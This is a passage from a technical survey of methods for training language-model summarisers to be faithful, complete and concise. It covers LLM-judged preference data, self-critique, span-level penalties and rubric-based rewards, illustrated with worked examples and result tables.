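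These tests mostly used news. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) covered nine domains, with texts of up to 10,462 words. The researchers collected 2,025 summaries from nine models, and chose documents because they seemed to have made at least one model hallucinate. Three annotators checked each sentence while able to see a language model's verdict and reasoning. In a comparison of annotation methods, this help raised agreement between annotators from 0.28 to 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

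The annotators rejected 19.31% of the errors the model had flagged and found errors in 2.59% of the sentences it had not flagged. Some of their agreement may reflect shared trust in the model, although the researchers replaced 20% of the tasks with checks to catch anyone who accepted its labels without question.

Concision was the hardest quality to judge automatically. Across the nine domains, GPT-4 Turbo, prompted separately for each principle, had correlations with human scores of 0.38 to 0.63 for faithfulness, 0.32 to 0.68 for completeness, and 0.02 to 0.49 for concision. Splitting summaries into atomic claims would avoid the problem with sentence boundaries, but FactScore, which does this, had correlations of only −0.13 to 0.10 for faithfulness because it often produced overlapping or incorrect claims to check.

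A single ranking of summarisers can mislead. In the human scores, Claude 2.1 was the most faithful of the nine summarisers at 97.4%, but it included only 50.4% of the key facts. GPT-4 Turbo was almost as faithful at 96.8% and included 66.3%. Both models are now long out of date.

### FeedSum and its four kinds of feedback

The human annotation for UniSumEval cost over $30,000, too much to repeat on the scale that training needs. For *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song and his colleagues used language models to score summaries instead. They took 2,000 documents from each of seven collections, covering news, how-to articles, government reports, medical papers, everyday conversations, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarised every document: three small older models such as BART, seven open large language models, and three proprietary ones, including GPT-4 Turbo.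 After the researchers excluded overlong documents and failed scores, about 125,000 of the 182,000 summaries remained.

The researchers scored these summaries using four methods. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the human averages in UniSumEval.

| Feedback | Judge | Scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Llama 3 8B | One rating from 1 to 5 | 0.358 |
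| One rating | Llama 3 70B | One rating from 1 to 5 | 0.470 |
| Three ratings | Llama 3 70B | A rating from 1 to 5 for each principle | 0.589 |
| Fine-grained | Llama 3 70B | FineSurE's three percentages | 0.649 |

For a single rating, the judge rates the summary's quality using a prompt that names no principles. The prompts for three ratings define each one. For faithfulness, they include the principle that a good summary contains only statements that follow from the source, and an instruction to penalise hallucinated facts. Comparing these two kinds of feedback therefore comes close to testing what written principles add with the same judge.

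To make preference pairs, the researchers averaged the three scores when a summary had all three. The chosen summary had to score at least 4 out of 5 (80%), and the rejected one at least one point (20 percentage points) lower. In the library example, Summary A (83%) and Summary B (58%) make a valid pair, and the summariser learns to prefer A.

That lesson depends on how the judge counts errors. If faithfulness were the share of supported claims, A would score 100% and B 75%. B's higher completeness would offset its lower faithfulness, so both would average 83% and there would be no pair. There would also be no pair if B kept its sentence-level score but used two sentences, because its average of 75% would be too close to A's.

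### What the feedback did to Llama 3

The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) with DPO on 92,000 pairs for each kind of feedback. Llama 3 70B then scored the results on 1,400 new documents using FineSurE's checks. Human annotators made the same kind of checks, by sentence and key fact, on a sample of 420 summaries, 70 from each of six models. Each cell below gives the automatic score, then the human score, as percentages.

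| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Concision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 86.4 / 90.2 | 58.3 / 63.6 | 45.0 / 78.4 | 63.2 / 77.4 |
| Weak judge | 83.6 / 86.8 | 59.4 / 66.9 | 45.3 / 82.6 | 62.8 / 78.7 |
| One rating | 87.8 / 94.7 | 59.5 / 67.5 | 51.4 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 82.0 |
| Three ratings | 88.9 / 92.5 | 58.1 / 66.4 | 51.6 / 86.9 | 66.2 / 81.9 |
| Fine-grained | 93.1 / 98.0 | 61.4 / 69.7 | 65.9 / 95.9 | 73.5 / 87.9 |
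| Llama 3 70B, no further training | 93.1 / 95.3 | 59.6 / 65.9 | 48.7 / 79.2 | 67.1 / 80.1 |

According to the annotators, fine-grained feedback reduced unfaithful sentences from about one in ten to one in fifty. It also raised the scores for completeness and concision. The resulting model, released as SummLlama3-8B, did better on average than a version of Llama 3 nearly ten times its size. The same training raised the larger model's average score in automatic evaluation from 67.1% to 77.9%.

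Rating summaries on three principles instead of giving one overall rating made almost no difference to the summariser's scores. The automatic average stayed at 66.2%, while the human average went from 82.0% to 81.9%. Faithfulness rose slightly in the automatic test and fell slightly in the human one. The three ratings had matched human judgements more closely than the single rating had, but, as in the Google study of AI feedback, this did not lead to a better summariser. The large gain came only when the judge applied the same three principles to individual sentences and key facts.

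The weak judge had the same size and base model as the summariser trained on its ratings. It gave most summaries a 3 or a 4, so a poor summary could easily be the preferred one in a pair. The human annotators found that training on these ratings made the summaries more complete and concise but less faithful. The overall average still rose, so the average alone would have hidden the loss of faithfulness.

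The human sample has only 70 summaries per model, so the standard error of a faithfulness score could be as large as four points. The rise from 90.2% to 98.0% is about twice the largest possible standard error for that difference, but the fall to 86.8% could easily be due to chance. The automatic tests support both changes. Training Gemma 2B, a much smaller Google model, with the weak judge also lowered faithfulness, from 55.8% to 50.7%, whereas fine-grained feedback raised it to 61.3%.

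The two sets of concision scores probably differ so much because they were based on different key facts. The annotators used UniSumEval's lists, which average about 11 facts per document and which people had checked against the source. The automatic test used facts extracted from reference summaries, which can be very short. In FeedSum's training data, the how-to references average 1.4 key facts and fewer than seven words. If only one sentence of a three-sentence summary matches such a list, the summary scores 33% for concision, even if the other two sentences are useful.

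### Better verdicts or harder pairs

Fine-grained feedback changed both the accuracy of the scores and which summaries ended up in the pairs. With three ratings, 81.2% of the rejected summaries came from the small older models and 0.3% from the proprietary ones. With fine-grained feedback, the figures were 30.9% and 18.9%. The older models' share of the chosen summaries also rose, from 5.1% to 19.3%.

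Pairs from the coarser ratings therefore mostly taught Llama 3 a skill it already had, writing like a large language model and not like BART. Pairs from the fine-grained ratings more often compared two fluent summaries by modern models, whose only difference might be a single unsupported sentence. The improvement may have come from more accurate verdicts, from harder comparisons, or from both.

The researchers matched only the number of pairs across the kinds of feedback. They would also need to match the mix of summarisers to separate these explanations. The advice for a developer building a dataset like FeedSum is the same under either explanation, since the finer scores produced both changes. Which explanation is right matters more for a developer whose candidate summaries all come from one model, because those pairs would compare similar summaries however a judge scored them.

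A second problem is that Llama 3 70B provided both the training scores and the main evaluation, using the same checks. A summariser could learn that judge's mistakes and score higher in the evaluation because of them. When the team rescored the summaries with GPT-4o, fine-grained feedback still came first, averaging 70.2%, compared with 65.1% for one rating and 64.3% for three. But the gain in faithfulness over the untrained model fell from 6.7 points to 3.7. GPT-4o and the human annotators also applied FineSurE's definitions, so none of these tests shows whether readers would prefer the summaries by some other standard.

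### When the principles conflict

The team also made sets of pairs using only one of FineSurE's scores at a time, with the same thresholds, and trained a separate summariser on each set. The automatic scores show how much training on each principle lowered the scores for the others.

| Principle used in training | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Concision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
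| Faithfulness | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Completeness | 84.6 | 64.0 | 43.8 |
| Concision | 87.7 | 49.3 | 89.2 |
| All three, averaged for each pair | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |

Training for concision nearly doubled the concision score but lowered the completeness score by nine points. A summariser can be concise by including only the most obvious key fact, and nothing in its training signal discourages this.

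Training for completeness lowered faithfulness, but only by 1.8 points. Summaries that mention more have more chances of error. The key facts may also contribute to the drop, because FeedSum took them from reference summaries, including those of CNN/DailyMail, where Stiennon and colleagues had found unsupported additions.

Suppose the reference for the library story included saving money as the reason for the closure. That motive would become a fifth key fact, and Summary B would score four out of five (80%) for completeness while Summary A scored two out of five (40%). Under the rule for pairs, B would become the chosen summary and A the rejected one, and the summariser would learn to include the motive. With the original four key facts, B scores only 75% and the rule produces no pair. UniSumEval reduces this risk by having people check each key fact against the source, which removed 164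 of the 2,673 machine-written facts.

By comparison, training for faithfulness alone lowered completeness by only 0.6 points and greatly improved concision. Adding the other two principles lowered faithfulness by only 1.1 points and raised completeness by 3.7. Averaging the scores before choosing pairs also worked better than training three summarisers and averaging their parameters, which gave 90.2% for faithfulness, 60.8% for completeness and 59.1% for concision.

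### DPO compared with other training methods

The researchers also used the same scores to train summarisers in other ways. The simplest was supervised fine-tuning on one summary per document, which they tried choosing in several ways. They also tried PPO with a reward model trained on the fine-grained pairs, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from summaries labelled good or bad one at a time instead of in pairs. The last column of the table gives the average share of single words, three-word sequences and five-word sequences in a summariser's output that do not appear in the source, so a higher value means less copying.

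| Training of Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Concision (%) | New wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning on human references | 77.4 | 49.6 | 66.6 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the best summary overall | 89.4 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the most faithful summary | 90.3 | 54.5 | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| PPO | 84.2 | 55.8 | 42.6 | – |
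| KTO | 80.9 | 59.3 | 78.8 | – |
| DPO | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Fine-tuning on human references lowered faithfulness by nine points, which again shows that models can learn to invent details by imitating human summaries. Using the most faithful machine summary as the reference raised faithfulness, but the model also copied much more from the source. DPO raised faithfulness further and left the amount of new wording almost unchanged, so copying can't explain its gain. The researchers think fine-tuning encourages copying because it gives the model only one acceptable summary of each document, whereas preference pairs can include several.

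KTO's average score was almost the same as DPO's, at 73.0% and 73.5%, but KTO improved concision while reducing faithfulness below that of the untrained model. The researchers suggest that methods that judge each summary alone tend to improve mainly the weakest score, in this case concision, while methods that compare summaries keep the three scores more balanced.

The PPO result is weaker evidence about the algorithm itself, because the reward model was built on Llama 3 8B and its scores had a correlation of only 0.781 with those of the 70B judge. DPO learned directly from that judge's verdicts. A better reward model might have changed the result, and Stiennon and colleagues had improved summaries with PPO four years earlier.

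The paper gives the DPO model's completeness score as 0.614 in the main results, 0.914 in a comparison of datasets and 0.641 in the comparison of algorithms. Only 0.614 fits the average of 0.735 given in all three places, so the other two are presumably misprints.

DPO needed fewer pairs than the researchers used. Faithfulness reached 91.4% with 13,000 pairs and 93.7% with 23,000, then stayed at about 93%, while concision continued to improve. Even 5,000 FeedSum pairs raised the average score to 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for about 1,000 pairs based on UniSumEval's human judgments. Pairs from SynFac-Edit, a clinical dataset with artificially edited summaries, lowered the average score to 62.4%.

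### Later attempts to balance the scores

An equal average fixes the trade-off between completeness and concision in advance, which doesn't suit every reader. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) trained a summariser so that this balance can be changed through the prompt. They compared it with SummLlama3-8B and plain Llama 3.1 8B on short news stories, how-to articles and conversations. Each cell in the table gives the completeness score followed by the concision score, both from GPT-4o.

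| Model | Asked for completeness (%) | Asked for concision (%) | Asked for balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 / 52 | 57 / 76 | 70 / 69 |
| SummLlama3-8B | 63 / 73 | 46 / 99 | 68 / 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after control training | 72 / 64 | 52 / 92 | 75 / 85 |

SummLlama3's summaries remained more concise than complete even when the prompt prioritised completeness. Training on a fixed average had made it a better summariser overall but less responsive to instructions. The new training kept most of the plain model's flexibility and raised its scores for balanced summaries.

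The method ranks 15 candidate summaries of each document and trains the model to give the better ones higher probability. The ranking score depends on the prompt. When it asks for completeness, the score is

$$S^* = \text{com} + \text{con} - \delta\,(\text{con} - \text{com}) = (1+\delta)\,\text{com} + (1-\delta)\,\text{con},$$

where com is completeness, con is concision and $\delta$ sets the strength of the preference. For concision, the two weights change places. For balance, the score loses $\delta$ times the gap between the two. Two further loss terms push up the quality of the model's own summary and move its ratio of completeness to concision in the direction the prompt asks for.

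These rankings do not take faithfulness into account. In the library example, Summary B ranks above Summary A under all three prompts because it covers more key facts and is equally concise. Liu and colleagues report that faithfulness nevertheless remained high. When they replaced concision with faithfulness, they found that the prompt could also steer between faithfulness and completeness.

Their evidence that completeness and concision conflict is weaker than it looks, because the way they selected summaries creates much of the negative correlation. They removed summaries that scored 100% or 0% on both, then kept those with at least one score above a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the correlation between FineSurE's two scores fell from −0.04 to −0.85. If every remaining summary has one score near the top and none has two perfect scores, a higher score on one quality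 will usually go with a lower score on the other. The drop in completeness when the FeedSum team trained for concision is better evidence of a conflict.

In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) multiplied the scores instead of adding them. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several summaries of a document and rewards each one relative to the group. Before multiplying a summary's scores, they subtracted the group's lowest score on each quality and added 0.1. The product is a simple form of hypervolume.

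Suppose the group contains three summaries, scored for faithfulness and completeness. The first scores 100% and 50%, the second 75% and 75%, and the third 87.5% and 62.5%, so each summary's scores add up to 150%. Under the product rule, the first two receive $0.35 \times 0.1 = 0.035$ each and the third receives $0.225 \times 0.225 \approx 0.051$. Training therefore favours the third summary, which is not the worst of the group on either quality.

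The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to improve coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source, which is close to faithfulness. On BillSum, a collection of American bills, adding the scores lowered consistency from 0.843 to 0.823, while multiplying them raised it to 0.853. On news articles, consistency rose from 0.820 to 0.903 with addition and 0.926 with multiplication. They also had to reward summaries for staying near the usual length, because training on the quality scores alone made the summaries very short.

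UniEval, an automatic evaluator based on question answering, supplied both the reward and the test scores in this study. In *UniSumEval*, its faithfulness scores correlated with human scores at −0.22 on government reports, probably the domain closest to bills, and at 0.11 on news. The product rule clearly balanced UniEval's scores better than addition did, but the study gives little evidence that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

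*ReFeed* (2025) balances faithfulness, completeness and concision after the summary is written, by training a model to revise it for all three together. The training examples come from a teacher model that generates reasoning about the feedback on a draft before revising it.

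## Learning from criticism of draft summaries, 2024–2025

A preference pair records which of two summaries is better but not why, and Summaries A and B of the library story differ in several ways. Criticism that locates the error can produce a pair with fewer differences. If a critic points out that the article gives no reason for the closure, and the summariser deletes "to save money" from B, the draft and its corrected version differ by only those three words.

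This matters because of how the DPO loss is calculated. A summary's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Both versions of B begin "The council voted to close the Mill Road library", so these words contribute the same amount to both sums and cancel when the loss subtracts one from the other. The remaining difference comes from the decision to add a motive and its effect on the words that follow. Summaries A and B share only their first three words, so nearly every other difference between them also affects training.

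The critique stage of Constitutional AI had also produced drafts and rewrites, but it trained the model only on the rewrites. The studies from 2024 onwards used the faulty drafts too, as rejected examples.

### Edited pairs from clinical notes

Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imitate a doctor editing discharge instructions. The GPT model first listed its edits, each an instruction to add or omit something, and then applied them. The researchers made preference pairs in two ways. In one, the GPT model made a reference summary worse, and the original was the chosen summary. In the other, it tried to improve a draft by a small fine-tuned model, and the edited version was the chosen summary.

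A doctor and two medical students reviewed ten samples. They almost always preferred the original reference to the spoiled version, but they preferred GPT-4's improved version to the draft only 27% of the time. They judged about half of GPT-4's additions to the drafts to have improved factuality, but only 12% of its deletions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that GPT-4 was better at damaging a good summary than at repairing a poor one. It was especially weak at finding statements to remove, which is most of a faithfulness critic's job.

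The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on the pairs with two methods, DPO and SALT. SALT aligns the two summaries word by word, raises the probability of the words they share and lowers that of words found only in the rejected summary. Two medical students compared 50 summaries with those of a supervised model. When Llama 2 was trained on pairs made from references that GPT-4 had spoiled, the students preferred its summaries for factual accuracy 60% of the time after DPO and 74% after SALT. With so few summaries, 60% is not clearly different from an even split. Training Llama 2 on the improved drafts made it worse than the supervised model.

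Mishra and colleagues also counted missing information as a factual error, and most of the spoiling edits that the reviewers found effective deleted useful facts. The pairs therefore trained completeness at least as much as faithfulness. They also transferred poorly to general summarisation. In the tests for *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, training on them lowered Llama 3 8B's average score from 63.2% to 62.4%. Completeness fell from 58.3% to 52.0% and faithfulness, inferred from the average, fell from 86.4% to about 79%, while only concision improved. The FeedSum team blamed the dataset's small size and clinical focus.

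### How a model criticises its own drafts

At Apple, Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, did without a stronger critic. In their method, SCRPO, one model writes the drafts, criticises them, rewrites them and then trains on the results. It needs documents, but no reference summaries or human labels. For each document, it works as follows:

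1. The model writes a one-sentence summary. Suppose it writes Summary B.
2. A second prompt has the model split the summary into atomic claims. Summary B has four: the closure vote, the petition, the staff offers and the wish to save money.
3. The model compares each claim with the document and labels it entailed, contradicted or neutral. The hallucination score $s$ is the share of claims that are not entailed, so Summary B scores 1/4, or 0.25.
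4. If $s$ is above zero, the model receives a list of the failed claims and rewrites the summary with as few changes as possible. Here, it should delete "to save money".
5. The model repeats these steps several times and keeps only the drafts in which it found an error. The chosen summary is the rewrite of the draft with the lowest score. The rejected summary is the draft with the highest score, in its original form.

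Suppose another draft states that the council voted 6–3 on Monday to close the central library to save money. The day, the building and the motive fail the check, so the draft scores 0.75 and becomes the rejected summary, while the corrected version of B becomes the chosen one. The two summaries differ greatly in faithfulness, but they no longer differ by a single error. The model also doesn't check its rewrites, so a chosen summary can still contain an unsupported claim. The clinical method of Seethakantha and colleagues, described earlier, repeats the check after each revision.

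For training, Hu and colleagues added a likelihood term to DPO:

$$\max_\theta\;-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right].$$

The new likelihood term, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards the model for keeping the chosen summary, $y_w$, probable. DPO alone doesn't ensure this. The DPO loss falls by the same amount whether the model doubles the chosen summary's probability and halves the rejected one's, or halves the chosen summary's probability and cuts the rejected one's to an eighth. The likelihood term adds $0.69\alpha$ to the objective in the first case and subtracts $0.69\alpha$ in the second.

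### What self-criticism changed

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 documents from each of XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and SAMSum (a collection of chat conversations). The table gives scores from MiniCheck, an automatic fact-checker that sometimes makes mistakes. Higher scores mean the source better supports the summary.

| Method | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum |
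|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Criticism and rewriting at the time of use | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.470 |
| Training on best and worst drafts, without rewriting | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.487 |
| Supervised training on the rewrites | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.498 |
| SCRPO with yes/no criticism | 0.748 | 0.803 | 0.498 |
| SCRPO with claim-level criticism | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.523 |
| SCRPO pairing one draft with its own rewrite | 0.828 | 0.876 | 0.566 |

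In the yes/no version, the model answers one question about whether the whole summary contains hallucinated information. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities for "yes" and "no", and the rewriting step receives only the comment that the summary is unfaithful. On CNN/Daily Mail, this worked almost as well as listing the failed claims. Claim-level criticism had a clearer advantage in GPT-4's ratings out of 5. On XSum, these were 4.16 for the untrained model, 4.25 after yes/no criticism and 4.38 after claim-level criticism. The difference is probably modest because the model has the document when it rewrites and can look for the error itself.

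The last row is closer to the three-word example. The model writes one draft with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable, and the researchers pair that draft with the model's own rewrite of it. These pairs gave by far the best MiniCheck scores, which fits the argument about narrow pairs, although the switch to beam search may have contributed. But relevance, which GPT-4 also rated out of 5, fell from 4.18 to 3.97 on XSum and from 4.21 to 4.03 on CNN/Daily Mail. Pairs made from the best and worst drafts raised relevance slightly on all three datasets, so the researchers used those pairs in their main method.

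Six annotators compared summaries from the model trained with the main method and from the untrained model, on only 80 XSum articles. They found the trained model's summary more faithful in 24% of comparisons, the untrained model's in 1%, and neither in 75%. They had to record a tie whenever both summaries contained an unsupported statement, so the results don't show how many ties were between faithful summaries, or whether one summary in a tie had fewer errors than the other. On general quality, the trained model won 31% of comparisons and lost 28%. The study reports no measure of copying, and it tested only one-sentence summaries, which leave little room for unsupported detail.

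### Why a model can learn from its own judgments

Checking one short claim against a document is easier than writing a whole summary without error, so a model may recognise mistakes that it still makes when writing. This explains why a model can learn from its own opinions, and why rewriting summaries when the model is in use also helps. Hu and colleagues think training works better than rewriting because it combines the model's knowledge from thousands of documents, whereas rewriting uses only one document at a time.

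Suppose the model flags 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and its mistakes follow no pattern. One round of rewriting leaves at least 40% of the unsupported claims in place. But across 10,000 documents, the rejected summaries will contain more unsupported claims than the chosen ones. Training can then make the model less likely to write such claims at all, including those it would have missed when checking.

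One of the study's examples is a report on a New Zealand election in which Labour won 50 seats and the National Party 49, in a parliament of 122. The untrained model wrote that Labour was one seat short of a majority. When it criticised and rewrote its summary, it introduced a new error by calling the result a tie. The trained model gave the seat counts and stated that neither party had enough to govern alone. In another example, a candidate claimed 17 of the 18 votes he needed. The untrained model turned this into the support of "17 out of 18 member states" and kept the error when it criticised and rewrote its summary. The trained model reported the claim correctly.

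The obvious objection is that a model can't correct errors it fails to recognise. More documents will help with occasional lapses, but not with errors the model consistently misses. If the model assumes that libraries always close to save money, it will accept that claim in every draft. The claim will then be about as common in the chosen summaries as in the rejected ones, so training won't teach the model to leave it out.

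Training on its own judgments can also make a model worse if it judges badly enough. Hu and colleagues repeated the XSum experiment with four sizes of Qwen2.5. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models improved, but the 0.5- and 1.5-billion models became significantly less faithful. Llama 3 8B also lost faithfulness in the FeedSum experiments when it learned from its own overall ratings, although it had no instruction to check facts when rating. The useful comparison is therefore between a model's ability to check summaries and its ability to write them. Neither study measured that gap directly or reported which kinds of error survived training.

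The benefits carried over to other kinds of document. Training on CNN/Daily Mail raised the XSum score to 0.793, more than training on XSum did. Training on XSum raised the SAMSum score only to 0.471, about the same as rewriting at the time of use.

### Pairs made without any criticism

Other researchers tried to avoid the critic's errors by not using a critic. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) relied on the observation that beam search tends to produce more faithful summaries than random sampling. Their method, MPO, trains with DPO, using a beam search summary as the chosen response and a randomly sampled summary as the rejected one.

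The rejected summaries of Reddit posts for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, were sampled so randomly that they were close to noise. They averaged 24.7 out of 100 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, while the model's beam search summaries averaged 89.2. Training raised the model's score to 91.6, whereas DPO on OpenAI's human preferences lowered it to 88.1. On the same posts, Mistral 7B improved more, from 87.9 to 92.1, and Llama 2 7B gained only 0.4 points.

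In a test of 100 summaries, people preferred MPO to the model trained on human preferences 51% of the time. This is weak evidence of which model is better, because the researchers chose 50 cases where AlignScore favoured MPO and 50 where it favoured the other model. People agreed with AlignScore in 69 of the 100 cases.

The two summaries in a pair can also be too similar. When Choi and colleagues replaced the random summaries with ones made by always choosing the most probable next word, the summaries in each pair overlapped heavily. AlignScore then fell to 52.0, and the model's summaries lost almost all resemblance to the references. Small differences are useful only if they consistently reflect errors, and nobody had checked whether these did. Repeating the original method for three rounds improved faithfulness, but the summaries copied more and more from the source, which is a familiar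 result.

*SCOPE* (2025) creates its unfaithful examples with a model that is not given the source and so has to guess at the content. In its human test, annotators compared 125 descriptions of data tables with those of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. They judged SCOPE's description more faithful in 40% of cases and less faithful in 15%, and the rest were ties. Describing tables differs from summarising documents, but it also requires the model to stay within a source.

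Hu and colleagues applied both methods to Qwen2.5 and found almost no benefit. MiniCheck scores on XSum were 0.694 for MPO, 0.713 for SCOPE and 0.701 for the untrained model. The comparison put both methods at a disadvantage, because they normally begin with supervised training on human-written summaries and the researchers skipped that stage. Still, the result suggests that noise and blind guesses don't resemble the errors a capable model makes when it has the document.

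### Penalising only the unsupported words

A more direct approach is to mark the unsupported words and lower their probability without penalising the rest of the summary. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarise documents from the same three datasets. GPT-4o then marked any text inconsistent with the source. The training set has 64,219 summaries with no marked errors and 47,678 with at least one. In Llama 3.1 8B's faulty summaries, the marked text made up 8% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, so rejecting the whole summary would penalise mostly sound text.

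The researchers tested three techniques. In each, a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the faulty summaries, and the faithful ones have weight $1-\epsilon$. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training loss on the marked tokens $H$, and unlikelihood training rewards the model for not choosing them:

$$L_{\text{ascent}}=\epsilon\sum_{t\in H}\log p_t,\qquad L_{\text{unlikelihood}}=-\epsilon\sum_{t\in H}\log(1-p_t).$$

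Here $p_t$ is the model's probability for the marked token. Both losses fall as $p_t$ falls. Gradient ascent pushes down the token's raw score, from which the model calculates $p_t$, with strength $\epsilon(1-p_t)$, while unlikelihood training does so with strength $\epsilon p_t$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, these strengths are $0.99\epsilon$ and $0.01\epsilon$. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely, and it keeps pushing however unlikely they become. In the experiments, gradient ascent helped only with $\epsilon$ at about 0.01, and larger values could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still worked with $\epsilon$ at 0.7.

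Task vector negation adjusts the model's parameters. The researchers train one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on faulty ones, and record how each copy's parameters change. They then add a share of the first change to the original model and subtract a share of the second. As they describe it, the second copy trains on whole faulty summaries, so it's unclear whether this technique uses the marked spans.

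The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, out of 5, of how consistent the SAMSum summaries were with their sources. The baseline is supervised training on the faithful summaries alone.

| Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
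| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

In one SAMSum conversation, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. The baseline summary had Robert providing the address, while the summaries from the models trained with gradient ascent and unlikelihood correctly had him asking for it.

The gains are small, and GPT-4o both marked the training errors and rated the results. AlignScore, which is independent of GPT-4o, also improved for every model and technique, but BARTScore, another automatic measure, often fell. Huang and colleagues did not validate GPT-4o's marks, report human ratings or compare their techniques with DPO. The strong results for task vector negation on the larger models also make it unclear how much locating the errors helped.

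### Rewriting for several principles at once

Criticism that covers only unsupported claims can cause a summariser to delete too much. Deleting all of Summary B would remove its invented motive but also lose three key facts. *ReFeed* measured this trade-off by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite summaries from UniSumEval under different kinds of criticism. The same model wrote the criticism using FineSurE's checks, and GPT-4o scored the rewrites.

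| Criticism used for rewriting | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Concision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Faithfulness | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Concision | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three, in one prompt | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| All three, with ReFeed's training | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

Rewriting for faithfulness alone barely changed completeness here, but two earlier methods with the same aim, ACUEval and DCR, lowered it to 43.8% and 42.8%. Surprisingly, criticism about completeness alone improved all three scores, perhaps because pointing out missing facts makes the model use the source again.

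ReFeed's main addition is training the rewriter to check whether the criticism is valid. The researchers gave a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-preview, each summary with its criticism and the best of 13 summaries of the same document. The model reasoned about which comments to accept and how to reconcile them. The researchers kept an example only if the rewrite improved all three scores and had no unfaithful sentences, then trained the 8B model on about 7,700 examples. They report that human evaluation showed the same trend as the automatic scores.

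Unlike SCRPO, ReFeed needs a draft, a critic and a rewriter every time someone requests a summary. It depends less on the critic's quality than an untrained rewriter that receives all the comments in one prompt. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced the 8B model as the critic, faithfulness rose by 3.2 points for the untrained rewriter but by only 1.9 points for ReFeed, which had already rejected some of the weaker critic's mistakes.

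## Rewards from checklists and fact-checkers, 2025–2026

The critics in the previous section listed a summary's faults so that a model could rewrite it. Developers can also turn such a list into a score and train a summariser to raise it. In 2023, Google's direct scoring used a single overall grade for each summary as the reward. Newer rewards combine a judge's answers to several narrower questions, or use an automatic fact-checker as the judge.

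### From a principle to a rubric

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, the general set of principles, from a rubric, which turns those principles into criteria for a particular input. A judge needs these criteria because a principle such as "be complete" doesn't specify which facts a particular summary should include. For the library story, "be complete" becomes four items, one for each key fact, such as "the summary gives March as the closing date". "Be faithful" becomes a fifth item, "every statement in the summary follows from the article". A developer can write the items by hand, or a language model can generate them from each document.

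The judge reads the article and the summary and scores each item, either as yes (1) or no (0) or on a longer scale. Shan and Shao note that yes/no items are easy to combine but coarse. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,s(c_k,x,y).$$

Here $c_k$ is one of the $K$ criteria, $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the judge's score for summary $y$ of document $x$ on that criterion, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. This sum replaces the learned reward in the reinforcement-learning objective, and the drift penalty works as before.

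### Weighted sums and vetoes

Suppose each key fact in the library rubric is worth one point and the faithfulness item is worth half a point. Summary A covers two key facts and passes the faithfulness item. Summary B covers three but fails the faithfulness item because it adds an invented motive, "to save money". B wins by 3 points to 2.5, so training makes invented motives more likely.

| Reward | Summary A | Summary B |
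|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, faithfulness worth 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, faithfulness worth 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Veto on unsupported claims | 2 | 0 |

Raising the weight to three points ranks this pair correctly, but the same weight can produce the wrong ranking on a longer document. If an article has twelve key facts, a summary that covers all of them and invents a motive scores 12, while a faithful summary that covers eight scores 11. A yes/no item also deducts points only for the first unsupported claim, so a summariser that has already invented one detail loses no more points by inventing another.

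A veto removes the exchange between coverage and invention by multiplying the coverage score by a second number, $v$:

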